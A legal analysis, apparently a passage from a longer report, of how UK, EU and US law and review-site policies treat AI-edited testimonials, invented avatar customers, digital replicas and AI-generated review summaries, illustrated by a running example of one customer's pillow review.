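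| Avatar tells an invented story | Yes, if viewers believe it and it matters to them | A disclosure that she isn't a customer may not be enough | Yes | Not involved |
| Replica of Denise reads her comment | No | Unclear | Probably not, if she is recognisable | Needed for her name, face and voice |
| Replica of Denise says her pain is gone | Yes, if it isn't | Would not cure the false claim | Probably not, if she is recognisable | Needed, but does not make the claim true |

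How § 255.2(c) applies to the replica is unclear because the provision calls for actual consumers in both the sound and the picture. Denise is an actual consumer, but neither the sound nor the picture is a recording of her. A cautious seller would add the label "Denise's own words, video made with AI". New York probably doesn't require such a label for the replica, even though a replica is more likely than an avatar to make viewers believe they are watching a real customer.

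## The UK ban on fake reviews and misleading review information

The main UK provision on fake reviews is paragraph 13 of Schedule 20 to the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which came into force on 6 April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, can enforce it without going to court. Like most of the US rules, UK law covers businesses that make, buy or use fake reviews, but it also requires the sites that publish reviews to keep fakes out. It expressly regulates what those sites produce from reviews, including star ratings and AI summaries.

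Schedule 20 lists 32 practices that are unfair "in all circumstances" under the Act. The CMA therefore doesn't have to show that a fake review was likely to affect anyone's decision, whereas the FTC has to show that a misrepresentation was material.

### The prohibited acts

Under paragraph 13, a business must not do any of the following:

- **Submit or commission banned reviews (13(1)).** These are fake reviews and reviews that hide an incentive. Commissioning means getting another person to submit or write one.
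- **Publish misleadingly (13(2)).** This covers both reviews and "consumer review information".
- **Publish without precautions (13(3)).** A publisher must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews, hidden incentives, and false or misleading review information.
- **Offer services to traders (13(4))** for doing or facilitating anything that 13(1) or 13(2) prohibits.

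The Act defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience", regardless of who or what wrote the text. If Denise asked a chatbot to turn her notes about the pillow into a review and the result was accurate, the review would be genuine. The regulator's guidance on the ban, the CMA's *Fake reviews* (2025), gives the opposite example of a trader who buys software-generated reviews that look like the work of individual consumers.

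The other definitions are broad too. "Writing" includes creating by any means, and the CMA counts an opinion spoken in a video as a review. A review can also appear in a marketing letter, so UK law doesn't need the US distinction between reviews and testimonials. An avatar that tells an invented story about sleeping on the pillow would be giving a fake review, but one that reads Denise's true comment probably would not, because the comment reflects a real person's experience. The seller might still be publishing her review in a misleading way if viewers took the avatar for the customer.

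A seller who prompts a language model to write a fake review is unlikely to escape the ban by arguing that the model is not "another person" and so nobody was commissioned. The seller submits the fake if it supplies the text to a review site, and publishes it if it puts the text on its own site. Schedule 20 separately bans falsely representing oneself as a consumer.

Businesses may pay for reviews that reflect a genuine experience if readers can tell they were paid for. Discounts, free products and loans on favourable terms all count as payment. A prize draw for reviewers probably doesn't, because it guarantees them nothing. The CMA also treats asking an employee to review the employer's product as commissioning a review, even without payment. If the pillow seller gave Denise a gift card for approving a warmer version of her comment, it would have to disclose the gift, and the new version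 would still have to match her experience. The US rule is stricter about rewards that depend on a positive review, which it bans even if readers know about them.

The ban on offering services could apply to companies like Rytr. The FTC abandoned its case against Rytr partly because it had not alleged that the company knew or should have known about deceptive use, whereas paragraph 13(4) does not mention knowledge. But the service must be "for" doing or facilitating a prohibited act, which may exclude a drafting tool that honest customers can use. In the CMA's example of a social media site that lets others sell fake reviews, the operator is aware of the sales. The ban would much more clearly cover a company that sells finished reviews by invented customers.

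### Scores, summaries and quotations

The Act defines consumer review information as "information that is derived from, or is influenced by, consumer reviews". Those reviews can be of a product, a trader or anything else relevant to a consumer's decision. Anyone who publishes consumer review information must not present it misleadingly and must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate.

Each customer's star rating is a review. The CMA lists the overall rating, such as an average a site calculates from those star ratings, as review information, along with review counts and rankings. An average that was once correct can become misleading, for example if the site removes fake reviews but doesn't promptly update the score.

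An AI summary also meets the definition, because the model produces it from reviews. The CMA lists "overall summaries" as an example of review information, and its guidance mentions AI-generated summaries elsewhere. A UK court or regulator would therefore not have to decide whether a "Customers say" paragraph is a review or a testimonial, which is the difficulty under the US rule.

Suppose a summary includes the claim that customers find the pillow cool, but no reviewer wrote this. The retailer would have a weak argument that a detail the model invented isn't "derived from" any review, because the summary as a whole comes from reviews and the Act also covers information that reviews merely influence. If the definition excluded invented details, the Act would cover accurate summaries but not the worst ones.

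It is less clear whether the retailer would be liable for every invented detail. Paragraph 13(3) requires only reasonable steps, but 13(2), the ban on misleading publication, has no such limit. If any false sentence in a summary broke 13(2), the limit in 13(3) would have little effect. So 13(2) is probably aimed more at how a business selects and presents information, such as when it tells its model to ignore criticism.

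The CMA explains that the law requires reasonable steps because reviews come from third parties, so a publisher may display a fake one inadvertently. This excuse is weaker for an AI summary, which the publisher's own software generated. A retailer that had tested its system and corrected errors quickly could still argue that it had taken reasonable steps. The guidance does not specify how many errors would be too many.

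An edited quotation may count as both a review and review information. The seller presents it as Denise's review, but also derived it from her original comment. The seller gains nothing by insisting on one description, because the ban on misleading publication covers both. The four written versions of her comment would probably fare as follows:

| Version | Likely result under paragraph 13 |
|---|---|
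| Corrected for grammar | Lawful, because it still reflects her experience |
| Shortened, without the smell | Possibly misleading, especially if buyers would care about the smell |
| Intensified | Fake, because her neck pain did not disappear |
| Merged with other customers' comments | Probably fake, because no one person had the experience |

The CMA tells traders not to limit the impact of negative reviews by editing them. Denise's comment was mildly positive with one complaint, so it isn't obviously a negative review. But the Act's examples of misleading publication are not exhaustive, and a seller who cuts the only criticism from a comment does much the same thing on a smaller scale.

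The seller could again argue that every detail in the merged version is true of someone, but the Act refers to "a person's" experience. Even if a court accepted the seller's reading, the text would still be information derived from reviews, and the seller would be presenting it misleadingly.

If the pillow doesn't relieve neck pain, the intensified version could also break Schedule 20's ban on false claims that a product can treat an ailment or injury.

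### What publishers must do

The CMA expects every publisher of reviews to have a clear, easy-to-find policy that prohibits fake reviews and explains its approach to incentives and review information. The publisher must also assess the risk that banned reviews or misleading information will appear on its site. If there is a risk, it needs ways to detect the material, investigate it and act on what it finds.

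The risk assessment should be based on evidence, such as activity on the site, reports from users and the results of earlier investigations. A publisher that reasonably concludes the risk is low may need to do little more, but it must update the assessment when necessary. The CMA expects more from sites where fakes could do more damage, including those that have many users or endorse sellers based on reviews.

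The guidance mentions AI summaries mainly as something to correct after a publisher finds a banned review. The publisher must remove the review and make sure that it no longer affects ratings, rankings or "AI-generated review summaries". If the retailer deletes a fake five-star review of the pillow but the summary still repeats the review's claim that the pillow cured someone's back, the retailer would also have to correct the summary or generate a new one. While investigating a suspicious review, the retailer should consider leaving it out of the overall rating, and it would make sense to leave it out of the summary too.

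The CMA does not give a method for testing whether a summary is accurate. But a summary is review information, so a publisher should include it in the risk assessment. The obvious precaution is to compare a sample of summaries with the original reviews, particularly for products where leaving out a complaint could affect someone's health.

A publisher cannot pass its duty to someone else. If a seller displays a rating from an outside review site, it may rely on that site's checks only if it has examined them and has reasonable grounds to trust them. The same reasoning should apply to a retailer that buys review summaries from a software company. The retailer could use the vendor's tests as evidence that it took reasonable steps, but it would need to know what the vendor had tested.

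The CMA also covers review reuse, which it calls "catalogue abuse". Products may share reviews if the customer's experience is likely to be materially the same. Different sizes of a product can therefore share reviews, unless, for example, the manufacturer makes them to different quality standards. This test separates useful reviews from misleading ones better than the fixed list of exempt differences in the FTC's abandoned proposal, but it gives sellers less certainty in advance.

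The same test applies when a product changes. If the seller replaces its foam pillow with a latex one, it should not present Denise's old review as a review of the new pillow. If only the stitching changes, the seller could probably keep the review. New reviews that complain about a change are one sign that the old ones no longer apply.

### How much is reasonable?

Businesses wanted to know what "reasonable and proportionate steps" would require. The law firm Travers Smith's *Preventing fake reviews* describes publishers as "in a tricky spot" because the answer depends on the facts of each case. A business that guesses wrong could face a large fine.

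The Coalition for Trusted Reviews, a group in which platforms work together against fake reviews, accepted in its response to the draft guidance that platforms should actively find and remove fakes. It welcomed the CMA's acknowledgement that no single approach would suit every platform, and said platforms therefore expected to interpret the guidance flexibly.

The CMA kept much of that flexibility. The final guidance contains no fixed checklist of detection tools, and the steps a publisher must take depend on its business model, the source of its reviews and the likely harm. A shop that publishes reviews only from its own customers can often check them against its orders, so it may need to do less than a search engine that publishes reviews of other companies' products. The CMA did not prioritise enforcement for the first three months, until July 2025, to give publishers time to adjust.

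But the CMA does not accept a lack of money or staff as a reason in itself to do nothing. Even a small trader that publishes only its own customers' reviews must take proportionate measures if there is a risk. This seems fair for simple precautions such as writing a policy and checking order records. It is harder to say what a small shop should do about fluent AI-written fakes, which even a specialist platform may struggle to identify.

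Stricter checks can also remove honest reviews. The CMA warns that deleting a genuine negative review may mislead consumers as much as publishing a fake positive one. In its March 2026 press release *Fake and misleading reviews*, the CMA tells shoppers to be wary of reviews that seem "a bit too slick". Slickness may help a shopper decide whether to read further, but it would be a poor reason for a site to delete a review, because an honest customer may have used AI to improve her writing.

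### What a UK site must do that a US site need not

Suppose a stranger posts a fake review of the pillow on a marketplace. If the marketplace did not write the review, pay for it or use it in an ad, the US rule's hosting exemption would normally protect it. In the UK, the marketplace would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep such reviews out, and would have to remove this one after identifying it. It would not be liable just because one fake got through.

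Other duties differ as well:

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and risk assessment | The CMA expects both from every publisher | The 2024 rule requires neither |
| Ratings and AI summaries | Paragraph 13 expressly covers them as review information | The FTC would usually have to rely on Section 5 |
| Giving positive reviews more prominence | The Act names this as an example of misleading publication | Not a breach of the rule's suppression provision, but may be deceptive under Section 5 |
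| Sites that review other companies' products | Covered, including search engines | The suppression provision covers only products the business sells |

A business that runs a shopping chatbot may have the same duties as one that runs a review page. The Act defines publishing to include making information available by any means, and a chatbot that tells a shopper what customers think of a pillow does that. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that such products must follow the same consumer rules as any others.

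### Promises from Google and Amazon

The CMA began its work on the large platforms before the ban. It started looking at several review sites in May 2020 and opened formal cases against Google and Amazon on 25 June 2021, according to its *Online reviews*. It was concerned that neither company was doing enough to detect fake reviews or punish the people behind them. Both eventually signed undertakings, which are formal promises to the regulator.

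Google signed undertakings on 19 December 2024, and the CMA announced them the following month. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of UK businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews and to stop those businesses from receiving new reviews. If a business reoffends, Google must remove all its reviews for at least six months. Google must also delete the reviews of people who repeatedly post fake reviews of UK businesses and ban them from posting, wherever they live. It must report on its compliance for three years. The CMA notes that the undertakings cover reviews of businesses and services but not, for example, reviews of products.

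Amazon signed undertakings on 8 May 2025, and the CMA announced them on 6 June. They cover product reviews and catalogue abuse, for which the CMA gives the example of five-star headphones whose reviews are mostly about a phone charger. Amazon promised to detect and remove such reviews quickly, and it can ban sellers who use them. The undertakings also set performance targets and provide for reducing the visibility and weight of suspicious reviews, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority accepts Amazon’s commitments to tackle fake reviews*.

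Giving a suspicious review less weight could also improve an AI summary, but only if the summary uses the reduced weight. A model that processes the full text of every review could still repeat a claim from a review that now has little effect on the star rating.

Neither company paid a fine. The CMA had opened both cases under the previous regime, when it could not impose fines itself. The sanctions that Google and Amazon agreed to are much more specific than anything in paragraph 13, and the CMA urged other publishers to compare their own practices with them.

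### Fines and open investigations

Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law. It can fine the business up to 10% of its global turnover, order it to change its practices and make it compensate customers. It can also fine a business up to 5% of turnover for breaking an undertaking and up to 1% for withholding information or providing false information, with additional daily penalties in each case.

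If the CMA provisionally decides that a business has broken the law, it sends a notice of its concerns, and the business can respond before a final decision. There is no legal deadline for finishing a case.

The CMA began by checking publishers' policies. On 25 July 2025, it announced that it had looked at more than 100 businesses and that 54 might not be complying with its guidance. Some had no visible policy against fake reviews, and others had policies that were unclear, incomplete or hard to find, according to the CMA's *Online consumer reviews*. The CMA wrote to all 54, and 90% made changes. The exercise examined what the businesses promised to do about fake reviews, not how many they let through.

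On 26 March 2026, the CMA opened its first five investigations into reviews under the new powers:

- **Autotrader**, a car marketplace, and **Feefo**, which moderated its reviews. The CMA is examining whether they left out one-star reviews and excluded them from ratings.
- **Dignity**, a funeral company, which may have asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria.
- **Just Eat**, a food delivery platform, whose rating system may have inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers.
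- **Pasta Evangelists**, a food company, which may have offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews.

The CMA has made no findings against any of them. Autotrader said it tries to be "responsible and compliant", according to Car Dealer Magazine's *Autotrader investigated by CMA as part of crackdown* (2026). The published descriptions of the five cases do not mention AI.

Dignity reported turnover of £326.3 million for 2024, and Pasta Evangelists reported £33.2 million. If the CMA used those figures, the maximum fine would be about £32.6 million for Dignity and £3.3 million for Pasta Evangelists. US penalties depend on how many violations a court counts rather than on turnover, so a business with high turnover and only a few fake or misleading reviews faces a much higher maximum fine in the UK.

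All five cases were still open on 14 October 2026, so none had led to a fine. *Direct consumer enforcement*, an update by the CMA's head of consumer protection (Cochrane, 2026), reports that by then the CMA had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines in other consumer cases since April and ordered over £2.3 million in redress. Three settlements over online pricing, with Gold's Gym, Wayfair and Buy It Direct, accounted for more than £6 million of the fines. In June, the CMA fined the ticket site StubHub nearly £900,000 for hiding compulsory fees and ordered refunds for more than 50,000 people, according to *StubHub stung for nearly £900k as the CMA cracks down* (Young, 2026).

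Just Eat's case is the most relevant to AI summaries because it concerns only review information, which the CMA's *Just Eat* (2026) describes as "like star ratings". The question is whether the platform's own system misrepresented customers' combined opinions, even if every individual rating was genuine. A retailer whose model turned mixed reviews into a favourable summary would face the same question.

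## EU law on misrepresented reviews and AI labels

Two EU laws apply to AI-altered testimonials. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits false and misrepresented reviews, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The AI Act requires companies to mark or label some AI-made content, whether or not it is true, so an ad can comply with one law and break the other.

### False and misrepresented reviews

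A directive tells EU countries what their own laws must achieve, so Danish authorities, for example, enforce this one through the Danish Marketing Practices Act. Like the UK's Schedule 20, the directive's Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The EU added two entries on reviews in 2019, and they have applied since 28 May 2022. In the consolidated text from the European Union (2026), they have the following effect:

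- **Point 23b:** A trader must not state that reviews come from consumers who used or bought the product unless it has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check.
- **Point 23c:** A trader must not submit false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote products, or commission someone else to submit them. It also must not misrepresent consumer reviews or social media endorsements for that purpose.

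Point 23b applies only to traders that make such a statement, so a site that makes no claim about who wrote its reviews does not break it. Article 7 of the directive still requires that site to tell shoppers whether and how it checks its reviews. The UK Act goes further and requires every publisher to take steps against fake reviews. A retailer that heads an AI summary "Customers say" may be making the claim that triggers point 23b, because most people understand a customer to be someone who bought the product.

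Point 23c's ban on misrepresenting reviews fits AI-altered testimonials well. Denise's comment about her pillow was a real review, and the seller misrepresents it by intensifying it. Unlike the main US ban, point 23c isn't limited to the customer's experience, so changing "would probably buy again" to "I'd buy it again in a heartbeat" could violate it too. An authority doesn't have to prove that the change affected anyone's decision.

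The directive does not specify how much a trader can change a review before misrepresenting it. The preamble to the 2019 amendment gives the example of publishing positive reviews and deleting negative ones. Cutting the only complaint from Denise's comment is similar, though the seller could reply that the example concerns whole reviews and that her verdict was positive anyway. The preamble also mentions transferring a consumer's approval to different but related content, which resembles moving her praise from the foam pillow to the latex one. The European Commission wrote its guidance on the directive, which covers consumer reviews and endorsements, before language models made rewriting reviews so easy.

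Point 23c covers invented customers less obviously. A seller who makes up a customer for its own ad does not clearly "submit" a review to anyone, and there is no genuine review to misrepresent. But the point also covers false endorsements, and another entry in Annex I bans traders from falsely representing themselves as consumers. If neither applied, an authority could use the directive's general ban on misleading practices. It would then have to show that the ad was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, which should not be difficult when the ad relies entirely on a customer's satisfaction.

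The general ban would also matter for a retailer whose AI summary invents a complaint, because point 23c covers only misrepresentations meant to promote products, and a false complaint discredits them.

BEUC (2025), which represents European consumer organisations, wants stronger rules on reviews in the planned Digital Fairness Act, an update of EU consumer law. Until the EU adopts the Act, points 23b and 23c remain its main rules on fake reviews.

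### Who must mark or label AI content

Article 50 of the AI Act divides the work between the company that provides an AI system and the business that uses it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the two roles:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is | A company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name | A business that uses an AI system under its own authority |
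| Main duty for testimonials | Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video | Visibly disclose deep fakes and some texts on matters of public interest |
| Who can notice the result | Anyone with a suitable detection tool | Anyone who sees or hears the content |

If the pillow seller types Denise's comment into an avatar tool, the toolmaker is the provider and the seller is the deployer. The seller cannot rely on the toolmaker's hidden mark, because viewers would need software to find it. A retailer that builds its own system to summarise reviews can be both provider and deployer.

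Denise has neither role if she asks a chatbot to improve her own review, because the Act does not cover personal, non-professional use. An influencer who regularly earns money from posts is a professional user, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Act also covers sellers outside the EU if they direct their ads to people inside it.

Providers must separately ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty applies to a shopping chatbot that answers questions about reviews, but not to an avatar in a recorded ad, since viewers cannot interact with it.

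These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, delayed other parts of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output under Article 50. That period has ended, so the marking and labelling duties now apply in full.

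The rules are more lenient for older ads. A seller must label an avatar video generated in August 2026 but not an identical one generated in July, though the Commission encourages sellers to label the older video too.

### When an invented customer is a deep fake

Under the AI Act, a picture, sound recording or video made or altered with AI is a deep fake if it "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and people would wrongly believe it to be authentic or truthful. A digital replica of Denise resembles an existing person, but an avatar depicts nobody in particular, so it seems at first sight to fall outside the definition.

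The European Commission reads "existing" more broadly to include anyone or anything that could plausibly exist, and its guidelines expressly mention realistic AI-generated avatars. On this reading, the woman in the sunny bedroom is a deep fake if viewers would take her for a real person. New York's disclosure law, by contrast, covers only performers whom viewers cannot identify as a particular real person.

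This reading fits the rule's purpose. If the rule covered only copies of real people, an advertiser could avoid the label by generating a new face, and viewers would be just as wrong about whether they were watching a customer. But this reading makes the word "existing" almost redundant, since the word would exclude little more than impossible things, such as dragons or people who fly unaided. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could adopt a narrower reading.

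Even then, the avatar's ad might need a label because of how it shows the pillow. The guidelines treat an AI-generated image of a product as a deep fake if it could mislead people about how the product looks or works, for example by making it look more appealing than it is. A photograph of a real product against an AI-generated background usually isn't a deep fake.

A label can be required even if the seller does not intend to deceive anyone. The seller must consider everyone who can reasonably be expected to see the ad, including older people and others who may find AI harder to recognise. Many people with stiff necks are elderly, so if the pillow seller advertises to them, it can't assume that viewers will notice an avatar's slightly unnatural lips. A talking cartoon pillow needs no label because nobody would think it was real.

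The Act has a lighter disclosure rule for deep fakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. Under the guidelines, a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product to persuade viewers to buy it still needs a full label, even if the advertiser calls the consumers fictional characters. The same applies to a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product.

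### Edits that need no mark

Providers do not have to mark output when the AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the material or its meaning. Some of the European Commission's examples correspond closely to what sellers do with testimonials:

- **No mark needed:** correcting grammar and spelling, minor stylistic polishing, translating text, transcribing speech and removing background noise.
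- **Mark needed:** summarising text, rewriting it in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning, replacing a face, and generating realistic speech in a particular person's voice.

The test depends on what the tool did to the text, whichever button the user pressed. The grammar-corrected version of Denise's comment needs no mark, but if a grammar tool reversed her meaning, that would not be standard editing. The provider may not know when this happens, so marking all but the most trivial edits might be safer.

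A written translation needs no mark, but a video dubbed in a copy of Denise's voice does, even if the German is accurate. The video may also need a visible label because it seems to show her saying words she never said. The exemption for written translations may be too broad, because it covers AI translations without requiring anyone to check them for exaggerated praise.

The shortened version does not fit clearly on either list. A tool that only selects or arranges existing content is outside the marking duty, and nearly every word in the shortened version is Denise's. But the exemption does not cover edits that affect meaning, and cutting her mention of the chemical smell changes what a reader learns from her review. Under consumer law, the seller must not misrepresent her review, whatever the toolmaker decides about the mark.

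### Written testimonials

Most AI-edited testimonials are text, and the definition of a deep fake doesn't include text. Deployers have to label AI-generated or manipulated text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission lists advertising copy and product descriptions as examples outside this duty, but only if they contain no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

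This qualification may apply to Denise's case. A seller can rewrite a customer's praise for a pillow's colour without a label, but a comment about a stiff neck is arguably a health claim. The seller could argue that one customer's stiff neck is not a matter of public interest, which the guidelines describe as something relevant to society at large. That argument is reasonable for a pillow but weaker for a supplement whose supposed customers report that it cured a disease.

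A seller doesn't need the text label if a person reviews the content and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must check the substance, including the facts, not only the spelling. If the seller then runs the approved text through an AI tool that changes it substantially, the exemption no longer applies.

Checking the facts in a testimonial would mean comparing the new version with Denise's original comment. Someone who did this honestly could not approve "My neck pain is gone!" The exemption therefore gives sellers a reason to make a check that a careful seller should make anyway.

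The exception for human-reviewed text is harder to use for AI summaries of reviews, because a marketplace with millions of products cannot have a person examine every summary and update. Most summaries won't need a visible label, because they cover matters of little public interest, such as whether a pillow stays cool. But if reviewers report that a baby's changing table collapses, a summary of their reviews concerns consumer safety, and the retailer would be wise to label it. Amazon already labels its summaries, though EU law does not require a label for every product.

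### The code of practice

Companies can show that they comply by signing the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026. The Commission says that it and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to comply. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to explain how its own methods meet the same legal requirements.

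The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the code's section for providers and 192 to its section for deployers. The providers include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Synthesia, which makes avatar videos. The list does not include TikTok, whose Symphony tool also supplies avatars. The deployers include the advertising group Dentsu, but 192 signatories can be only a tiny share of the businesses that use AI in their marketing.

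Deployers who follow the code must use an EU icon that is clear, recognisable and proportionate in size, according to the law firm Philip Lee. There are separate icons for fully AI-generated and partly modified content, and a basic AI marker to which a business can add text. On a video, the label must appear at the start, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. Under the Commission's guidelines, a label at the start is not enough if viewers are likely to join partway through.

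These icons, like the labels that New York and California require, do not show whether any customer had the experience described. A seller that uses the basic marker could add this information.

National authorities are the main enforcers of Article 50. They can fine a business up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

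### A lawful label on an unlawful testimonial

Disclosing the use of AI does not make an invented testimonial acceptable, according to the European Commission. It states that the duty to label deep fakes does not permit content that is unlawful under other rules, and gives misleading advertising as an example. EASA (2026), an alliance of European advertising self-regulators, similarly says that industry codes apply to AI-generated ads exactly as they do to any others.

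The two laws would probably treat the versions of Denise's comment as follows, if the seller makes them now and presents them as testimonials:

| Version | Visible AI label under Article 50? | Breach of the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected for grammar | No | No |
| Shortened, without the smell | Probably not | Possible, especially if buyers would care about the smell |
| Intensified | Only if it counts as public-interest text and nobody has properly reviewed it | Yes |
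| Merged with other customers' comments | Same as the intensified version | Probably |
| Avatar reads her true comment | Yes | Possible, if viewers take the avatar for the customer |
| Avatar tells an invented story | Yes | Yes, even with the label |
| Replica of Denise reads her true comment | Yes | Probably not, if she agreed and the tone is fair |

The seller may not have to put an AI label on the intensified quotation, but the quotation is still unlawful. The ad in which an avatar reads Denise's true comment may satisfy the directive if the script makes clear that the words are a customer's and that the woman on screen is not that customer. However, the seller still breaks the AI Act by leaving out the label.

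Strémy (2025), in *Unfair Commercial Practices in Digital Age*, argues that deepfakes can mislead consumers because they show people saying or doing things they never said or did. Denise did write the words the replica speaks, so the risk to buyers is smaller if the synthetic voice matches her mild tone. The seller also needs a legal basis under data protection law for using her face and voice, and a label does not provide one.

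### The Danish Facebook ads

Danish companies have advertised with invented customers. In November 2026, Juul (2026) reported the findings of the Danish fact-checking organisation TjekDet in *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* ("Unlawful on several levels"). Facebook ads showed apparently happy consumers recommending various companies' services, but the people were AI-generated and their reviews were made up. Some ads included AI-generated profile pictures, videos and personal stories.

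TjekDet had often found such ads in its investigations of foreign scams, but these were for legitimate Danish businesses. It showed three examples to Forbrugerrådet Tænk, a Danish consumer organisation, which judged all three misleading. That assessment is not a legal ruling, but the facts TjekDet reported would make a strong case under the directive, because no customer had the experiences the ads described.

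The companies argued in their defence that outside agencies had produced and published the ads. That defence may work under the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that commissions an ad without deciding or controlling whether and how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, so the agency has to add the label. A company that asked for AI-generated customers would find it much harder to avoid responsibility.

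The same defence is weaker under consumer law. The directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf, so an agency can be liable, but this doesn't release the company whose services the ad promotes. Point 23c expressly covers commissioning false endorsements and does not mention knowledge. A company could argue that it ordered an ad and not a false endorsement, but it is best placed to notice the problem, since it can ask the agency which customer is speaking and check its own records for that person.

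An agency that put the correct EU icon on one of these ads would have met its duty under Article 50, but the company would still have been advertising with praise from a customer who did not exist.

Agencies can face their own penalties for misleading marketing. An Aarhus marketing agency received a large fine in October 2026 over fake product-testing websites, according to *Falske testsider narrede forbrugere* (Zahle and Vibjerg, 2026). *Virksomhed bag ‘Bedst i test’-hjemmesider betaler bøde på 400.000 kroner* (Juul, 2026) reported the fine as 400,000 kroner, or about €54,000. The case concerned supposedly independent tests rather than customers' stories, but both rely on the credibility of someone who appears to have tried the product.

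## What review sites and advertising platforms allow

A review site can remove a review without showing that the review broke any law, and its rules bind customers as well as businesses. The large sites all want reviews to reflect real experiences, but they disagree about whether a customer who had one may let a chatbot write the review. Consumer law in the US, the UK and the EU generally allows this.

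### Customers who write with AI

Yelp has the strictest rule. The 2024 version of its *Content Guidelines* prohibits creating reviews with chatbots or other AI tools, "including using such tools to draft or revise". A reviewer who had a chatbot correct the spelling in a completely truthful review would break this rule. In February 2026, Yelp repeated that reviewers may not write with "third-party AI tools".

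Amazon and Trustpilot are more permissive. In December 2024, spokespeople for both companies said that customers could post AI-assisted reviews as long as these reflected their genuine experience, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*. As of May 2026, Amazon's *Community Guidelines* did not mention AI, but they require a "sincere and unbiased opinion", so a customer breaks the rules by posting an AI draft that is more enthusiastic than she is. Amazon also bans claims that a product cures a serious medical condition or severe symptoms, so a review could break the rules if a chatbot exaggerated a customer's modest relief into a cure.

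Google has separate policies for Maps, where people review places, and for Product Ratings, a program that displays customer reviews uploaded by shops. As of August 2026, Google's *Product Ratings policies* banned reviews "primarily generated by an automated program or artificial intelligence application". The word "primarily" seems to allow the use of AI to correct spelling. It is less clear whether a customer may type six facts and have the software expand them into three paragraphs, since the software would write most of the words but use only her facts.

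The same policies also give customers a reason to use AI, because Google may remove reviews with poor punctuation. Denise's original comment is at some risk under that rule because it lacks apostrophes, which the grammar-corrected version adds.

For Maps, Google's *Maps user-generated content policy* (August 2026) requires posts to be "based on real experiences and information".

Tripadvisor removes reviews that it identifies as written by AI. Its head of trust and safety, Becky Foley, said this helps users avoid a "sea of sameness", according to Travel Industry Today's *In Tripadvisor We Trust*. This reasoning would apply to honest reviews too, because accurate accounts of a hotel are less useful if they all sound alike.

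*Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) found that Yelp restaurant reviews and Amazon product reviews with detected AI use had significantly lower perceived quality. The result was similar for changes in the same reviewer's use of AI, so it isn't just that weaker reviewers are more likely to use it. The decline came from reviewers without an expert badge. The study could only measure AI use that software detected, so it might have missed customers who used AI lightly and whose reviews still sounded like them.

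Yelp's 2024 trust and safety report also cites a YouGov survey in which 88% of people who read reviews said platforms shouldn't allow AI-generated ones. But many of them may have been picturing reviews by invented customers, and they might not object to someone using AI to fix a typo in a real review.

### What a business may ask for, draft or edit

FTC staff accept that a brand can write a truthful post for an influencer to publish. Review sites are much stricter. Yelp's guidelines state that businesses "should never ask customers to write reviews", so a seller who emails a customer a draft review breaks the rules whether or not the customer uses it.

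On Google Maps, a business may ask for reviews but may not offer incentives or try to influence what customers write. PPC Land's *Google tightens Maps review policy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google also barred businesses from having staff seek a certain number of reviews, or reviews with "specific content" such as an employee's name. One consultant asked whether a restaurant could still say, "We'd love your review of our new menu item." Amy Toman, the specialist who spotted the change, thought the wording's implications "seem extreme" and that Google was probably concerned about staff contests, but Google had not confirmed this. Even on the narrowest reading, a seller who sends a customer a finished AI draft seems to be asking for specific content.

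Amazon lets sellers encourage customers to leave an unbiased, unrewarded review, but doesn't allow people to "create, edit, or post content about their own products or services". A seller who drafts Denise's review is creating content about its own pillow, even if she posts it. If the seller gives her a gift card for posting a warmer version, she breaks the rules too. Amazon's *About Promotional Content* (May 2026) also rules out reviews given in exchange for a prize draw entry, which probably wouldn't count as payment under UK law.

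Google's rules on rewarded reviews are looser for Product Ratings than for Maps. Shops may upload rewarded reviews if they disclose the incentive and it doesn't depend on the customer's opinion. But if reviews contain boilerplate, such as text a shop filled in for its customers, Google may remove them or block the shop's entire feed.

The Product Ratings policies also leave shops little room to edit reviews. A shop must upload all its reviews, including those with low ratings, and may not delete old ones. Google may remove incomplete reviews, which could include the version of Denise's comment that leaves out the smell. Shops must submit reviews in their original language, and Google offers shoppers a translation. A pillow seller that translated a German customer's review before uploading it would break this rule, although the FTC's Endorsement Guides would allow an accurate translation in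 an ad.

When a seller quotes a review in an ad, the rules of the company that carries the ad also apply. MGID, an advertising network, bans customer quotes and stories that advertisers have invented, exaggerated or passed off as real in its *Prohibited practices for advertising*. This would exclude the intensified version of Denise's comment and probably the merged one. A fair paraphrase might be acceptable, as long as the ad didn't present it as a quotation.

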